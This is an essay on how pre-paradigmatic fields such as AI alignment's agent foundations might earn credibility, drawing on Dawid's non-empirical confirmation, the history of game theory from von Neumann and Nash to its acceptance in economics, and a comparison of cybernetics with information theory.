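One could save the conjecture by defining a polyhedron as a solid whose total is two, but the conjecture would then be true by definition and uninformative. A better response is to restrict it to solids without cavities or tunnels. Anyone can check for those without calculating the total first, so the restricted conjecture could still turn out false. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this excludes the bored cube, which has a tunnel and still gives two. The exception suggests a deeper question about how the three numbers are related in all polyhedra. Mathematicians found that a tunnel lowers the total by two, a simple cavity raises it by two, and each hole in a face raises it by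 one. The bored cube has one tunnel and two faces with holes, so the changes cancel out.

A definition therefore clarifies a question if people can apply it without already knowing the answer, if applying it could lead to an answer its authors don't want, and if that answer would still bear on the original question. Suppose someone defines an "aligned" AI system as one that never acts against human interests, and concludes that aligned systems are safe. This only relabels the question, because nobody can pick out the aligned systems without first finding out which ones are safe. The 2016 criterion is better because its authors might have found that no algorithm could meet it.

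In Lakatos's history, the definitions improved because people kept finding counterexamples. So an outsider who can't judge a definition could ask the people who proposed it which earlier versions failed and which counterexample defeated each one. If they can't name any, they may have chosen the definition because it sounded right.

### Dawid's case for trusting untested theories

String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and aims to bring gravity and the other forces into one theory. Many of its practitioners have trusted it for decades, although no experiment has confirmed it. The philosopher Richard Dawid argues that this trust can be reasonable. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), he holds that evidence confirms a theory if it raises the probability that the theory is viable, meaning that its predictions agree with all the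 data anyone could collect within some range, such as up to a given energy. Evidence can confirm a theory only slightly in this sense, and the theory need not predict that evidence.

Dawid describes three kinds of non-empirical evidence:

- Scientists have searched hard for alternatives to the theory and found none.
- The theory explains things that nobody designed it to explain.
- Similar theories in the same field have usually passed their tests.

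All of them are meant to support one further hypothesis, that very few possible theories fit what we know. If so, the one scientists have found is more likely to be right. Dawid regards the mechanism that predicted the Higgs boson as a particularly strong example. Physicists were already nearly unanimous in trusting it before experimenters discovered the boson in 2012.

Dawid accepts that none of the three arguments is enough alone. A failure to find alternatives might only mean that scientists weren't diligent or clever enough. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a theory has no viable rivals, and that a thorough search has a 90% chance of finding a rival if any exist. If the search finds nothing, the probability that there are no rivals rises from 10% to about 53%, by Bayes' theorem. If a half-hearted search with only a 10% chance of finding an existing rival finds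 nothing, the probability rises only to about 11%.

A good record helps here, because scientists' lack of ability can't explain why their theories keep passing tests. Unexpected explanations help show that researchers understand the new subject well enough for the old record to be relevant. Dawid therefore requires confirmed theories elsewhere in the field, and says that non-empirical evidence has never been conclusive in any science.

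But a closed community could produce all three signs without being right. It can fail to find alternatives because it doesn't hire the people who would propose them, or because it rejects their proposals as not addressing the problem. It can find surprising connections between ideas because the same few people developed them from the same assumptions. And it can assemble a good record by remembering only its successes.

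Daniele Oriti's *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) makes a detailed version of this case. Oriti works on quantum gravity, where string theory is one approach among several, and he thinks Dawid is too generous to string theory. He argues that there has never been a time when a whole community could think of only one explanation. Before experiments have decided the matter, theorists conclude that there are "no alternatives" by choosing requirements that rule the others out. He also rejects consensus as evidence, because it results partly from earlier non-empirical judgements and partly from social pressures. In his view, unexpected explanations count only once the theory has explained what it was meant to explain, so string theory's beautiful applications in mathematics don't yet support it as physics. Judging the track record requires knowing how often the same signs picked out theories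 that failed, and a list of successes can't show that.

*String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) adds that general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics fit awkwardly into the track record Dawid needs, and that string theorists will find his arguments attractive as a justification for their theory's dominance. Dawid responds to doubts about the "no alternatives" argument by saying that the starting probabilities it needs are plausible "in a successful research field" (quoted in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, 2023).

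That reply may help physicists, but it doesn't help agent foundations, which has no comparable record of theories that later passed tests on advanced AI systems. So by Dawid's own conditions, an absence of rivals and a few elegant connections can't yet justify much trust in the field's results. Oriti recommends that researchers develop serious alternatives to every theory, including the ones they believe. This is good advice, but it demands a lot of work from a field with only a few dozen people. A less demanding version would be to pay somebody outside the field to look for alternatives.

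### Whether expected discarding destroys credibility

Some people who follow alignment research think the word "pre-paradigmatic" is itself a reason for outsiders to distrust the field. Their argument has four premises:

1. Members of a pre-paradigmatic field don't agree on what good work is.
2. Once such a field settles on a standard, it discards most of its earlier output, perhaps more than 80%.
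3. If a field will later discard a result, the result doesn't deserve belief now.
4. Outsiders can't tell beforehand which results will survive.

Outsiders should therefore put little trust in any particular result, and researchers who call their own field pre-paradigmatic have admitted this.

The 80% is a guess, although Kuhn's history of early electrical research, with its many abandoned theories, makes a high figure plausible. Established sciences discard a lot too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* describes a view shared by Karl Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend, on which new theories reject, replace or reinterpret earlier results. This alone doesn't destroy a field's credibility, since physics deserved credibility in 1900 even though many of its theories were later replaced. The cases still differ, because engineers still use Newton's mechanics, while hardly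 anyone uses the theories of electricity that Franklin's replaced.

The third premise is the weakest, because people discard work for many reasons. A theorem remains true after everyone has lost interest in it. Work can also be valuable because it fails. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's came out at about 35.5, so Prout's followers blamed impure samples and kept improving the methods of purification. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. Lakatos argues that the work would have been worthwhile even if Stas had been right, because it overturned one theory of purification after another. (Stas was not entirely right. Chemists later learned that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, which chemical methods could not separate.)

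Theorists can eliminate options in the same way, as when game theorists refuted the conjecture that every cooperative game has a stable set. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about inferring an irrational agent's goals ruled out one approach to alignment. But discarding an idea eliminates an option only if somebody finds out why the idea failed and writes down the reason. If researchers drop an approach because the grant ran out, the next group may well try it again.

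The fourth premise is largely true of a theorem's importance but not of its correctness, which outsiders with the right training can check today.

The argument is therefore a fairly good reason not to accept the field's claims on its members' word, but a poor reason not to fund the research. This is Laudan's distinction between acceptance and pursuit. Suppose a foundation gives $200,000 to each of 20 projects, and each has an independent 5% chance of producing a result worth $10 million. The foundation should expect any given project to fail, but it spends $4 million for an expected return of $10 million and has a 64% chance of at least one success. Low confidence in the proposed solutions also does not make the problem less real. If advanced AI is dangerous, the unreliability of current alignment theory is a reason to do more research.

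The calculation depends on somebody recognising the successful project. If nobody can, the foundation has paid for a valuable result that it cannot distinguish from the other 19.

### Looking back at old results

One proposed test of whether a field can recognise good work is to ask its members which results from some years ago they still count as progress, then compare their answers with what members thought at the time. Where nobody recorded an opinion, citations or forum votes from that time can be used instead. Suppose researchers in 2016 had ranked 50 papers, and their successors in 2026 chose the ten that had mattered most. If eight of those ten were in the original top ten, compared with the two expected by chance, the field's early judgements predicted its later ones well.

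A low score is hard to interpret because it may mean either that the early judgements were bad or that researchers in the field have since changed their minds for bad reasons. The result also depends on the interval, since a check on Young's experiment after ten years would have recorded a failure. Citations also favour whatever was popular first, because people cite what others have cited, and an excellent paper that nobody noticed in 2016 may not be on the list.

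The check can't detect an error that the field's members have shared throughout, so astrologers would probably do very well on it. Most people who thought the early work was worthless will have left, leaving the rating to those who stayed and the students they trained.

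## Game theory from 1944 to its acceptance in economics

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. It took its modern form in 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Most economists ignored the theory for almost thirty years but now teach it in ordinary courses. We can therefore compare the results its founders valued most with the ones their successors kept, which nobody can yet do for agent foundations.

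### A praised book that few economists used

Martin Shubik recalls in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955* that Princeton University Press wanted an outside subsidy of $4,000 before it would risk publishing the manuscript, although he adds that it was extremely large. Shubik came to Princeton as a graduate student to learn game theory, and he warns that his memoir is impressionistic and biased.

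Reviewers liked the book. According to Tom Siegfried's *A Beautiful Math* (2006), one mathematician thought posterity might count it among the major scientific achievements of the half-century. In 1946 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about it.

The best-developed part of the theory dealt with two players, one of whom gains whatever the other loses. In one such game, each player shows one side of a coin, and one player wins a dollar from the other if the sides match but loses a dollar if they don't. A player who always shows heads will lose to anybody who notices, but a player who shows heads or tails with equal probability breaks even on average whatever the opponent does. In 1928 von Neumann had proved that every finite game of this kind has a value. By randomising in the right way, one player can guarantee at least that amount on average, and the other can prevent them from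 getting more. The 1944 book added a theory of measurable utility, a notation for what each player knows at each move, and a theory of how coalitions form in larger games.

Morgenstern taught in Princeton's economics department, where his graduate seminar on game theory had four students. His colleague Jacob Viner liked to say that if game theory could not even solve chess, it could hardly help with economic life, which is far more complex. Viner was conflating whether a solution exists with whether anyone can find it. Game theory implies that chess has a solution, in that either White can force a win, Black can, or each can force a draw. It doesn't identify which of these is true, because there are far too many possible games to search. The existence of a solution is still a mathematical result, but economists who wanted to predict prices had some reason to be disappointed.

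Other economists objected to particular assumptions. William Baumol questioned the assumption that utility could be measured. The theory of coalitions assumed that players could pass utility to one another like money, and the prevailing view in the 1950s was that this made the theory almost useless. Shubik and Lloyd Shapley pointed out in 1953 that cooperative game theory could do without this assumption, but a full theory without it came considerably later.

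### Mathematicians as judges

Princeton's mathematics department took up game theory. Albert Tucker ran a research seminar there whose members included Shapley, Shubik, John Nash, David Gale and Harold Kuhn. The US Office of Naval Research paid for much of this work under a programme that the mathematician Mina Rees had designed, according to *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, Weintraub's (2016) review of Paul Erickson's history of the field.

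Shubik remembers that the mathematicians had no special interest in game theory. They let people work on any branch of mathematics, as long as a senior professor was convinced that the problem was interesting and the work was done well. The review was demanding, although it didn't involve a journal. A topologist with nothing to gain from game theory could find a gap in a proof, and nobody had to decide whether the theorem would ever help an economist. The mathematicians neither knew nor cared what the economics department thought.

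Judging work by proof also limited von Neumann's influence over the field he had founded. In 1952, on a train from New York, Shubik suggested to him that Nash's new theory of equilibrium might be valuable in economics. Von Neumann replied that he didn't particularly like it, and that a theory based on cooperation made more social sense. He felt similarly about Shapley's work on the value of a game to each player. But Nash had already published his theorem in two leading journals, and von Neumann's dislike of the theory was no reason to doubt the proof.

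Economists shared fewer standards for judging such work, so a paper's reception could depend on who read it. Friedrich Lutz, who taught Shubik economic theory, failed one of Shubik's term papers at the same time as *Econometrica* accepted it for publication. The Econometric Society had founded the journal to promote mathematical economics, so its referees probably looked for different things than Lutz did. The story comes from Shubik himself, and the journal may have been wrong to accept the paper.

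Many of Tucker's group also worked for or advised the RAND Corporation. RAND began as a research department of the Douglas Aircraft company, with Air Force support, and became independent in 1948. Its mathematicians studied duels, in which each side must decide when to fire, and pursuits, such as a fighter plane chasing a bomber. They also had people play games in experiments, which could reveal failed predictions that checking proofs could not. *The Role of the Cowles Commission and RAND Corporation* (Takami, 2019) reports that players in the experiments Nash took part in did not behave as the theory predicted.

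A few economists shared the mathematicians' standards. In June 1949 the Cowles Commission, a research institute for mathematical economics in Chicago, held a conference on planning and production under a contract with RAND. About fifty people attended, and 34 papers were presented. Düppe and Weintraub (2013), in *Siting the New Economic Science*, found that the participants took mathematical rigour for granted and cared little about older disputes over how to do economics. Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu, who both belonged to this circle, later used Nash's equilibrium as a mathematical tool to help prove that a competitive economy can have prices at which supply matches demand. Most economists still did not use it as a theory of how people behave.

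### Stable sets and the game without one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted to know how the players in a game with three or more people would share the winnings. Their answer was the stable set. One division of the winnings *dominates* another if some group of players would all get more under it, and the group can secure those amounts without help from anyone else. A set of divisions is stable if it meets two conditions:

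- No division in the set dominates another division in the set.
- For every division outside the set, some division in the set dominates it.

Suppose three people divide a dollar by majority vote, so that any two of them can take all of it. Consider the three divisions in which two people get half each:

(½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½), (0, ½, ½)

A change from (½, ½, 0) to (½, 0, ½) benefits only the third person, who can't outvote the others. Every other change within the set also benefits only one person, so the set meets the first condition. In a division outside the set, such as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the second and third people each get less than half. They would both prefer (0, ½, ½), and they have the votes to impose it. Every division outside the set leaves at least two people with less than half, because if two people each had at least half, they would have the whole dollar between them and the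 division would be in the set. The set is therefore stable.

But the same game has infinitely many other stable sets. One contains every division in which a particular person gets 10 cents and the other two share the rest. Any other fixed amount below 50 cents also gives a stable set. Every possible division of the dollar belongs to at least one stable set, so the theory doesn't exclude any division. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were content with this because they thought of a stable set as something like a social convention, and a society might well have a custom of giving the outsider 10 cents.

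Von Neumann and Morgenstern had no proof that every game has a stable set, and admitted that a game without one would require a fundamental change in their theory. Shubik recalls that people at Princeton thought that if von Neumann conjectured it, it was probably true. Shapley and Donald Gillies looked for a proof or a counterexample. They found some very odd stable sets, including one that could incorporate a researcher's signature, but they didn't settle the question.

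In November 1967, 23 years after the book appeared, William Lucas disproved the conjecture that every game has a stable set. He had worked on it since his time at Princeton, and he described a ten-player game without a stable set in a RAND memorandum. He gave a detailed proof in *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution* (1968), and the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published his three-page *A game with no solution* (1968). Shortly before the memorandum, his *A Counterexample in Game Theory* (1967) had refuted two of Shapley's conjectures with a five-player game. Shapley had stated them at an informal Princeton conference in 1953, and the only report of that conference was a duplicated typescript.

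These corrections came slowly. Few people were looking for a counterexample, and von Neumann's reputation may have discouraged others from trying. However, von Neumann and Morgenstern had said they lacked a proof, so careful readers knew which part of the theory might fail. When Lucas's proof appeared, it didn't matter which school he belonged to or whether anybody liked the result. The definite failure also gave later researchers a starting point. For example, *What is a VNM stable set, really?* (Nisan, 2021) proposes a more general kind of stable set that always exists, in which players may have different beliefs.

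### Nash equilibrium and how players reach it

Nash published his alternative in 1950, in a one-page paper, when he was a 21-year-old doctoral student. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, gives the formal definition. Let ŝ be a list of strategies, one for each player, and let uᵢ be player i's payoff. The list is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every other strategy sᵢ that the player could choose,

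uᵢ(ŝ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, ŝ₋ᵢ),

where ŝ₋ᵢ stands for what everyone else is doing.

Suppose two firms make parts that have to fit together, and each must choose standard A or standard B. Their profits, in millions of dollars, are as follows, with Firm 1's profit given first:

| | Firm 2 chooses A | Firm 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 chooses A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both firms choose A, neither wants to change, so this is an equilibrium. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, even though both would earn more with A, because a firm that switched alone would earn 0 instead of 2. In the only other equilibrium, each firm chooses A with probability 2/5. Either choice then earns a firm 1.2 on average (3 × 2/5 for A and 2 × 3/5 for B), so it has no reason to prefer one.

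Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided players can randomise. He considered the rule that matches each list of strategies, one per player, with the players' best replies to it. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list is a best reply to itself, which makes it an equilibrium.

The proof establishes that an equilibrium exists, but not how the players would reach it. Suppose Firm 1 starts with A and Firm 2 with B. If Firm 1 switches first, both end up with B and earn 2 each. If Firm 2 switches first, both end up with A and earn 3 each. If they switch at the same time, their parts still don't fit, and they may keep switching forever. Nash would not have said that this game has a solution, because he used that word only for games in which the players can each pick a strategy from a different equilibrium and still be in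 equilibrium.

### Why economists neglected the idea

Giocoli quotes a count of citations to two of the field's most important papers. From 1966 to 1983, Nash's 1950 paper received 63 and von Neumann's 1928 paper received 50, or about three a year each. The figures exaggerate the neglect somewhat, since an author could cite Nash's longer 1951 article or the 1944 book instead. But even some game theorists made little use of Nash equilibrium. Guillermo Owen's widely used textbook, first published in 1970, mentioned it only twice.

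Giocoli blames a mismatch between Nash's published work and the economics of the time. Since the 1930s, economists had been trying to explain how people learn and revise their plans until those plans fit together. Nash's dissertation ended with a section on this kind of learning. In it, players drawn at random from large populations play the same game many times and gradually notice which strategies do best. If they come to use only those strategies, average behaviour in the populations forms an equilibrium. Nash left this section out of the 1951 article, so economists who read the article found a proof that an equilibrium exists. The interpretation that soon became standard required players to know the whole game and work out what everyone else would do.

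The missing section might have interested economists, but it would not have solved their problem, because Nash assumed that each strategy is used with a stable average frequency. He could therefore conclude that behaviour reaches an equilibrium if it settles down, but not that it will settle down. For example, the two firms that keep switching standards at the same time never reach a stable pattern.

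The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks, contrary to Giocoli, that publishing the section would have harmed Nash's idea. The section resembled the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot's model of 1838, in which two firms take turns to choose the output that earns them most, given what the other is producing. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. A firm's best reply to an output of q is then (12 − q)/2. If one firm starts at 0, the other produces 6, the first replies with 3, and the next outputs are 4.5, 3.75 and 4.125. They converge on the Nash equilibrium of 4 each. Critics had attacked Cournot's model because each firm keeps assuming that its rival won't react, although the rival always does.

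Giocoli replies that economists were given a version without the learning process and didn't want it. In 1959 Shubik presented Cournot's result purely as a point from which neither firm would move, partly to give Nash's idea a respectable precedent in economics, but most economists remained uninterested. This is decent evidence that leaving out the learning process didn't help, though it doesn't show that including it would have.

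Giocoli's account also does not easily explain why economists neglected von Neumann, whose 1928 paper they cited even less than Nash's. In a two-person game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player has good reason to use von Neumann's strategy without knowing anything about the opponent, because it guarantees a minimum result. A broader cause probably contributed too, and Giocoli mentions that few economists after the war knew enough mathematics.

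As Weintraub summarises Erickson's book, game theory was a loose collection of notations, metaphors and theorems from which different groups took different parts, and never a single theory that economists accepted or refused. Military researchers treated the two-person theory as a branch of optimisation, and by the 1960s they preferred operations research and systems analysis, a broader method of comparing weapons and policies. Theories of games with many players fell out of favour. As a result, Shubik noticed, operations research textbooks had a perfunctory chapter that treated game theory as almost the same thing as linear programming, a method for allocating resources, while economics textbooks had next to nothing on game theory.

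Erickson's account better explains why game theory as a whole declined, and Giocoli's better explains why economists did not rescue Nash's part of it. The two accounts are compatible, but neither fully explains why economists changed their minds about game theory.

### How acceptance came

By the late 1950s, the early excitement about game theory had faded. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), the mathematically trained social scientists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa recalled a "naive band-wagon feeling" that it would solve innumerable problems in sociology and economics, or at least make them solvable within a few years. They wrote that this had not happened and that many social scientists were disillusioned.

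Their own book did much to keep the subject alive, because people who weren't mathematicians could read it. According to *This Week's Citation Classic*, a retrospective note, the book was the basic introduction for at least two decades and stayed in print until 1986. The economist Thomas Schelling said that he would not have won the Nobel Prize without Raiffa. Zeckhauser, in *Howard Raiffa and Our Responsibility to Rationality*, writes that game theory had been "mostly lying fallow" until the book came out. That is hard to reconcile with Shubik's memory of an avalanche of new problems at Princeton, unless "fallow" means that few people outside mathematics were using the results.

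Political scientists were quicker than economists to see a use for game theory. In 1954 Shapley and Shubik proposed a measure of voting power. If voters join a coalition one at a time, a voter's power is the proportion of all possible orders in which that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. For example, if three shareholders own 49%, 49% and 2% of a company, any two of them have a majority, so the second to join is always decisive. Each shareholder is second in two of the six possible orders, so all three have the same power, one-third. The *American Political Science Review* accepted the paper within a few months, to Shubik's surprise.

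Biologists found an unexpected use for the theory. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price published an analysis of why animals often hold back in fights. They looked for strategies that no rare alternative can displace once nearly all of a population has adopted them. Maynard Smith learned of Nash's work only when Peter Hammerstein, a former student of the German economist Reinhard Selten, pointed out that such a strategy is a Nash equilibrium. Animals don't need to work out what their opponents will do, because natural selection favours the strategies that succeed. This reasoning was close to the argument Nash had cut from his dissertation, and some economists later adopted it to avoid assuming that people are perfectly rational.

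Game theory broke through in economics with problems that older theories handled badly, especially those involving a few competitors who each know something the others don't. John Harsanyi worked out how to analyse such games in the late 1960s. Auctions were a good test of his method. When several oil companies bid for a field of uncertain value, the highest bid tends to come from the company that has overestimated the value most. Winning therefore suggests that the winner's estimate was too high, so a sensible company bids less than its own estimate. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2000) credits Robert Wilson's work on such auctions with leading an "explosive adoption" of game theory by economists from the early 1970s.

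Stanford had a reason to put this strongly, since Wilson taught there. Giocoli describes game theory in the 1970s as a subject for specialists, at least a decade away from standard economics textbooks, and the low citation counts up to 1983 support his description. The dates fit together if researchers on auctions and competition between firms took up game theory in the 1970s and the rest of the profession followed in the 1980s. Giocoli considers David Kreps's 1990 microeconomics textbook the landmark. Nash, Harsanyi and Selten shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 1994.

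Economists accepted Nash equilibrium without settling the old question of how players reach it. In 1988 Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang proved that players' beliefs form an equilibrium if the payoffs, the players' rationality and the beliefs themselves are all common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Few real markets meet this condition. Giocoli finds that game theorists still disagree about what question Nash equilibrium answers. Economists seem to have accepted the concept anyway because they could apply it to so many problems.

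The founders of game theory were much better at judging proofs than at predicting which ideas would matter most. Von Neumann's opinion would have carried great weight among Princeton's game theorists around 1950, and he would have chosen the stable set over Nash equilibrium. Nash's theorem and von Neumann's theorem of 1928 are both still sound.

### The field's own journals and societies

Game theorists had no specialist journal for more than 25 years. They published in mathematics and economics journals, and in *Contributions to the Theory of Games*, a set of volumes in a Princeton mathematics series. Some results appeared only where few people would find them. Herbert Scarf presented an important proof about markets at a Princeton conference whose proceedings, Shubik says, are difficult to locate. Most economists could not read the result until Debreu and Scarf published a somewhat more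 general version in a journal in 1963.

Morgenstern founded the *International Journal of Game Theory* in 1971, according to the Game Theory Society's page on the journal. Lucas, whose counterexample had damaged Morgenstern's theory, became the journal's editor in 1974. A second journal, *Games and Economic Behavior*, began in 1989. Researchers on dynamic games, which unfold over time, formed their own society in Helsinki on 9 August 1990, according to that society (ISDG 2024). The Game Theory Society, which covers the whole field, began work on 1 January 1999, more than four years after the Nobel Prize, according to its page *The Society*.

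The first journal appeared just as economists were becoming interested and almost twenty years before Kreps's textbook, while the general society came after economists had accepted the field. The journal may have helped, but it can't have created the standards by which game theorists judged one another's work, because those came from mathematics and were decades older. If Morgenstern had started a journal in 1945, he would have had few qualified referees beyond the people he already knew, and the mathematicians would have had less reason to read the papers.

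### How much the military money mattered

The US Navy and Air Force, unusually rich patrons for a small field, supported game theorists when most economics departments had no interest in hiring them. In the early 1950s RAND also had a couple of million dollars from the Ford Foundation for research on human behaviour. This support fits Frickel and Gross's proposition about key resources. The military money also influenced what people studied. In Erickson's view, it helped turn the two-person theory into a theory of optimisation, although von Neumann and Morgenstern had meant it as an alternative to the optimisation theories economists already used.

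Düppe and Weintraub warn against giving the military too much credit, and find many histories of post-war economics thin and unconvincing because the writers see the military-industrial complex everywhere. Nash's work supports their caution. According to Erickson, military planners wanted to understand how real opponents deal with trust and power, and had little use for Nash's plan to treat all bargaining as moves in a larger game without binding agreements. Biologists also took the theory further after military interest had declined. But by then the armed services had paid for a generation of specialists, and nobody can know whether the field would have lasted through the 1950s without that money.

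A single history also can't show how often strict proofs are enough to keep a field going. Other groups may have proved their theorems just as carefully and then broken up because nobody needed the results. Game theory does show that researchers can reliably catch mathematical errors long before anyone agrees on what the mathematics is for. A poorer field could get its proofs checked cheaply, but it would struggle to match game theory's salaries. Lucas spent years on a conjecture that most economists had never heard of, and RAND published the answer.

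## Cybernetics compared with information theory

Even while economists ignored game theory's proofs, Princeton's mathematicians could check them. Cybernetics, another field of the 1940s, gave mathematicians much less to check. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named the field and set out its ideas in *Cybernetics* (1948). In the same year, Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories founded information theory with the paper "A Mathematical Theory of Communication".

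The two fields had a lot in common. Wiener and Shannon both worked on military problems during the Second World War and measured information with nearly the same mathematics, and Shannon attended some of the meetings at which cybernetics took shape. But cyberneticians applied their ideas to almost everything, whereas Shannon warned information theorists to be careful outside communication engineering. Electrical engineers still learn information theory, but few American universities teach cybernetics under that name. This is only one pair of fields, though, and they differed in more than scope.

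### What the two theories claimed

Cyberneticians studied systems that use information about their own output to control themselves. *The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, Stephan's review of Ronald Kline's history of the subject, gives the example of a household thermostat. A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. The heating changes the room's temperature, which in turn determines whether the heating stays on. Engineers call this loop feedback.

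Feedback can also make a system overshoot repeatedly if its response is delayed. If the radiators stay hot for twenty minutes after the boiler stops, the room keeps getting too warm, then too cold. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients behaved like this. Rosenblueth knew that people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, may reach for a pencil, overshoot it and swing back and forth. In 1943 the three men published a paper that used feedback to explain purposeful behaviour without supposing that a future goal causes present actions.

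Physiologists could investigate the comparison between a thermostat and a trembling hand because they could measure the error and the delay in both. It is much harder to say what corresponds to the thermometer in a society. The historian Slava Gerovitch explains in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) that cyberneticians regarded machines, organisms and societies alike as control systems that pursue goals through feedback. Wiener used this vocabulary to argue that a market economy doesn't correct itself and only goes through cycles of boom and failure. Soviet economists used it to describe central planning as a giant feedback system. Wiener and the Soviet economists could both use the vocabulary because it didn't commit them to a measurement that could prove them wrong.

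Shannon's theory was narrower. He ignored what messages mean and measured only how much uncertainty they remove. As Issues in Science and Technology's *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* explains, the result of a coin toss takes one bit to report, whatever depends on it. Shannon also calculated the most information that a channel can carry. If the channel has a bandwidth of W hertz, the signal has average power P, and random noise of a standard kind has power N, the capacity in bits per second is

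C = W log₂(1 + P/N).

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise can carry at most about 30,000 bits per second. Shannon proved that engineers can send information at any rate below the limit with as few errors as they like, if they use a good enough code and accept a delay. Above the limit, some errors are unavoidable. Anyone who knows the theorem can therefore tell, without examining the invention, that an inventor who promises 40,000 error-free bits per second on this line is mistaken. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, remarks that ingenious people stopped proposing schemes that resembled perpetual motion machines. Pierce was not a neutral observer, since he had been Shannon's colleague at Bell Laboratories.

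Mathematicians did not immediately welcome information theory. Joseph Doob, who reviewed Shannon's paper in 1949, wrote that it was "not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". Others, including Brockway McMillan and Aleksandr Khinchin, began to publish more rigorous treatments in 1953. Pierce thinks Doob missed both the engineering value of Shannon's work and the new field of mathematics it had opened.

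### The Macy conferences

Cybernetics grew out of ten conferences that the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation paid for in New York between 1946 and 1953. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them, and people could attend only by invitation. The guests included Wiener, John von Neumann, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, the linguist Roman Jakobson and the psychiatrist Ross Ashby. The conferences were originally about feedback in biological and social systems, and the organisers added "cybernetics" to the title after Wiener's book appeared.

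At a meeting like this, a psychiatrist can ask an engineer what feedback means and get a competent answer, but the engineer can't tell whether the psychiatrist has described a patient correctly. Each guest therefore has to take much of what the others say on trust. By contrast, everyone in Albert Tucker's seminar at Princeton could follow a proof about games. The organizer of an invitation-only meeting also chooses its critics, and an outsider who thought the whole approach mistaken was unlikely to be invited.

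*A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) reports that only the last five conferences produced written proceedings. Outsiders could learn about the first five only from people who had been there. The published volumes consisted largely of edited discussion, which is hard to criticise because people in conversation try out ideas they wouldn't defend in a paper.

The public was enthusiastic anyway. Wiener's book had sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949, although it contained a lot of difficult mathematics, and Kline suspects that many buyers didn't read it. According to Stephan, grant proposals that mentioned cybernetics were greatly favoured in the 1950s. The field therefore had fame and money early, without anyone having to test its claims about societies.

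### How disciplines lent one another legitimacy

Some cyberneticians claimed to be producing a universal science. Ashby wrote that their subject was all possible machines, and that whether anyone had built a particular one was only of secondary interest. *How to Be Universal* (Bowker, 1993) examines the rhetorical strategies they used to support such claims. Sociologists of science use the term "obligatory passage point" for something other researchers have to go through to do their own work, such as a laboratory with the only suitable instrument. Bowker describes the cyberneticians' strategy as a "distributed passage point". They offered concepts such as feedback, information and noise to researchers in many disciplines at once, instead of trying to control a single passage point.

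This allowed what Bowker calls legitimacy exchange, in which disciplines lend one another authority. For example, a psychiatrist might describe neurosis as faulty feedback and cite engineering to show that feedback is an exact science. An engineer who wants to build a thinking machine could then cite the psychiatrist as evidence that minds work by feedback. Both claims now look better supported, although neither person has checked the other's work.

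An endorsement is evidence for a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. The psychiatrist and the engineer would have cited each other either way, so their citations are not evidence for either claim. The citations can still impress a foundation or a dean, who sees that two respected disciplines agree.

Borrowing an idea from another discipline tests it when the borrower has to rely on the idea and could find out that it fails. Wiener and Bigelow's question to Rosenblueth was a test of this kind, because a physiologist might have answered that no such patients exist. To learn whether a field's supporters in other disciplines have tested its work, an outsider could ask what they would have had to give up if the work had been wrong.

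### A laboratory, a society and a lost journal

Heinz von Foerster, who edited the Macy proceedings, founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958. The laboratory was the leading American centre for cybernetics in the 1960s and early 1970s. Ashby moved there from England, and the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela often visited. In the early 1970s Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which cut off the laboratory's government funding because its research had no military mission. Von Foerster retired in 1976.

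The American Society for Cybernetics dates from 1964, eleven years after the last Macy conference. Umpleby, who later became the society's president, attributes its founding more to the Cold War than to a wish to continue the conferences. During the 1960 presidential campaign, Americans worried that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Some officials then began to worry about a "cybernetics gap". In October 1962 John Ford, who led a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) task force on the subject, was warning Attorney General Robert Kennedy and others about Soviet cybernetics when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted the talk. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought the idea of a gap "ridiculous in the extreme" but convened a panel of experts at the president's request.

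According to Umpleby, the society's founders were a Washington lunch club whose members worked at the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission, IBM and elsewhere. Two reviews of Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* give the CIA more of the credit. The review published by the British Society for Literature and Science refers to the agency's covert patronage, and the one in *Issues in Science and Technology* says the agency created the society. Ford belonged to the club, so the accounts differ little. By all three accounts, a rival government's interest in cybernetics helped the field gain an American society, but that interest was not evidence that the research was good.

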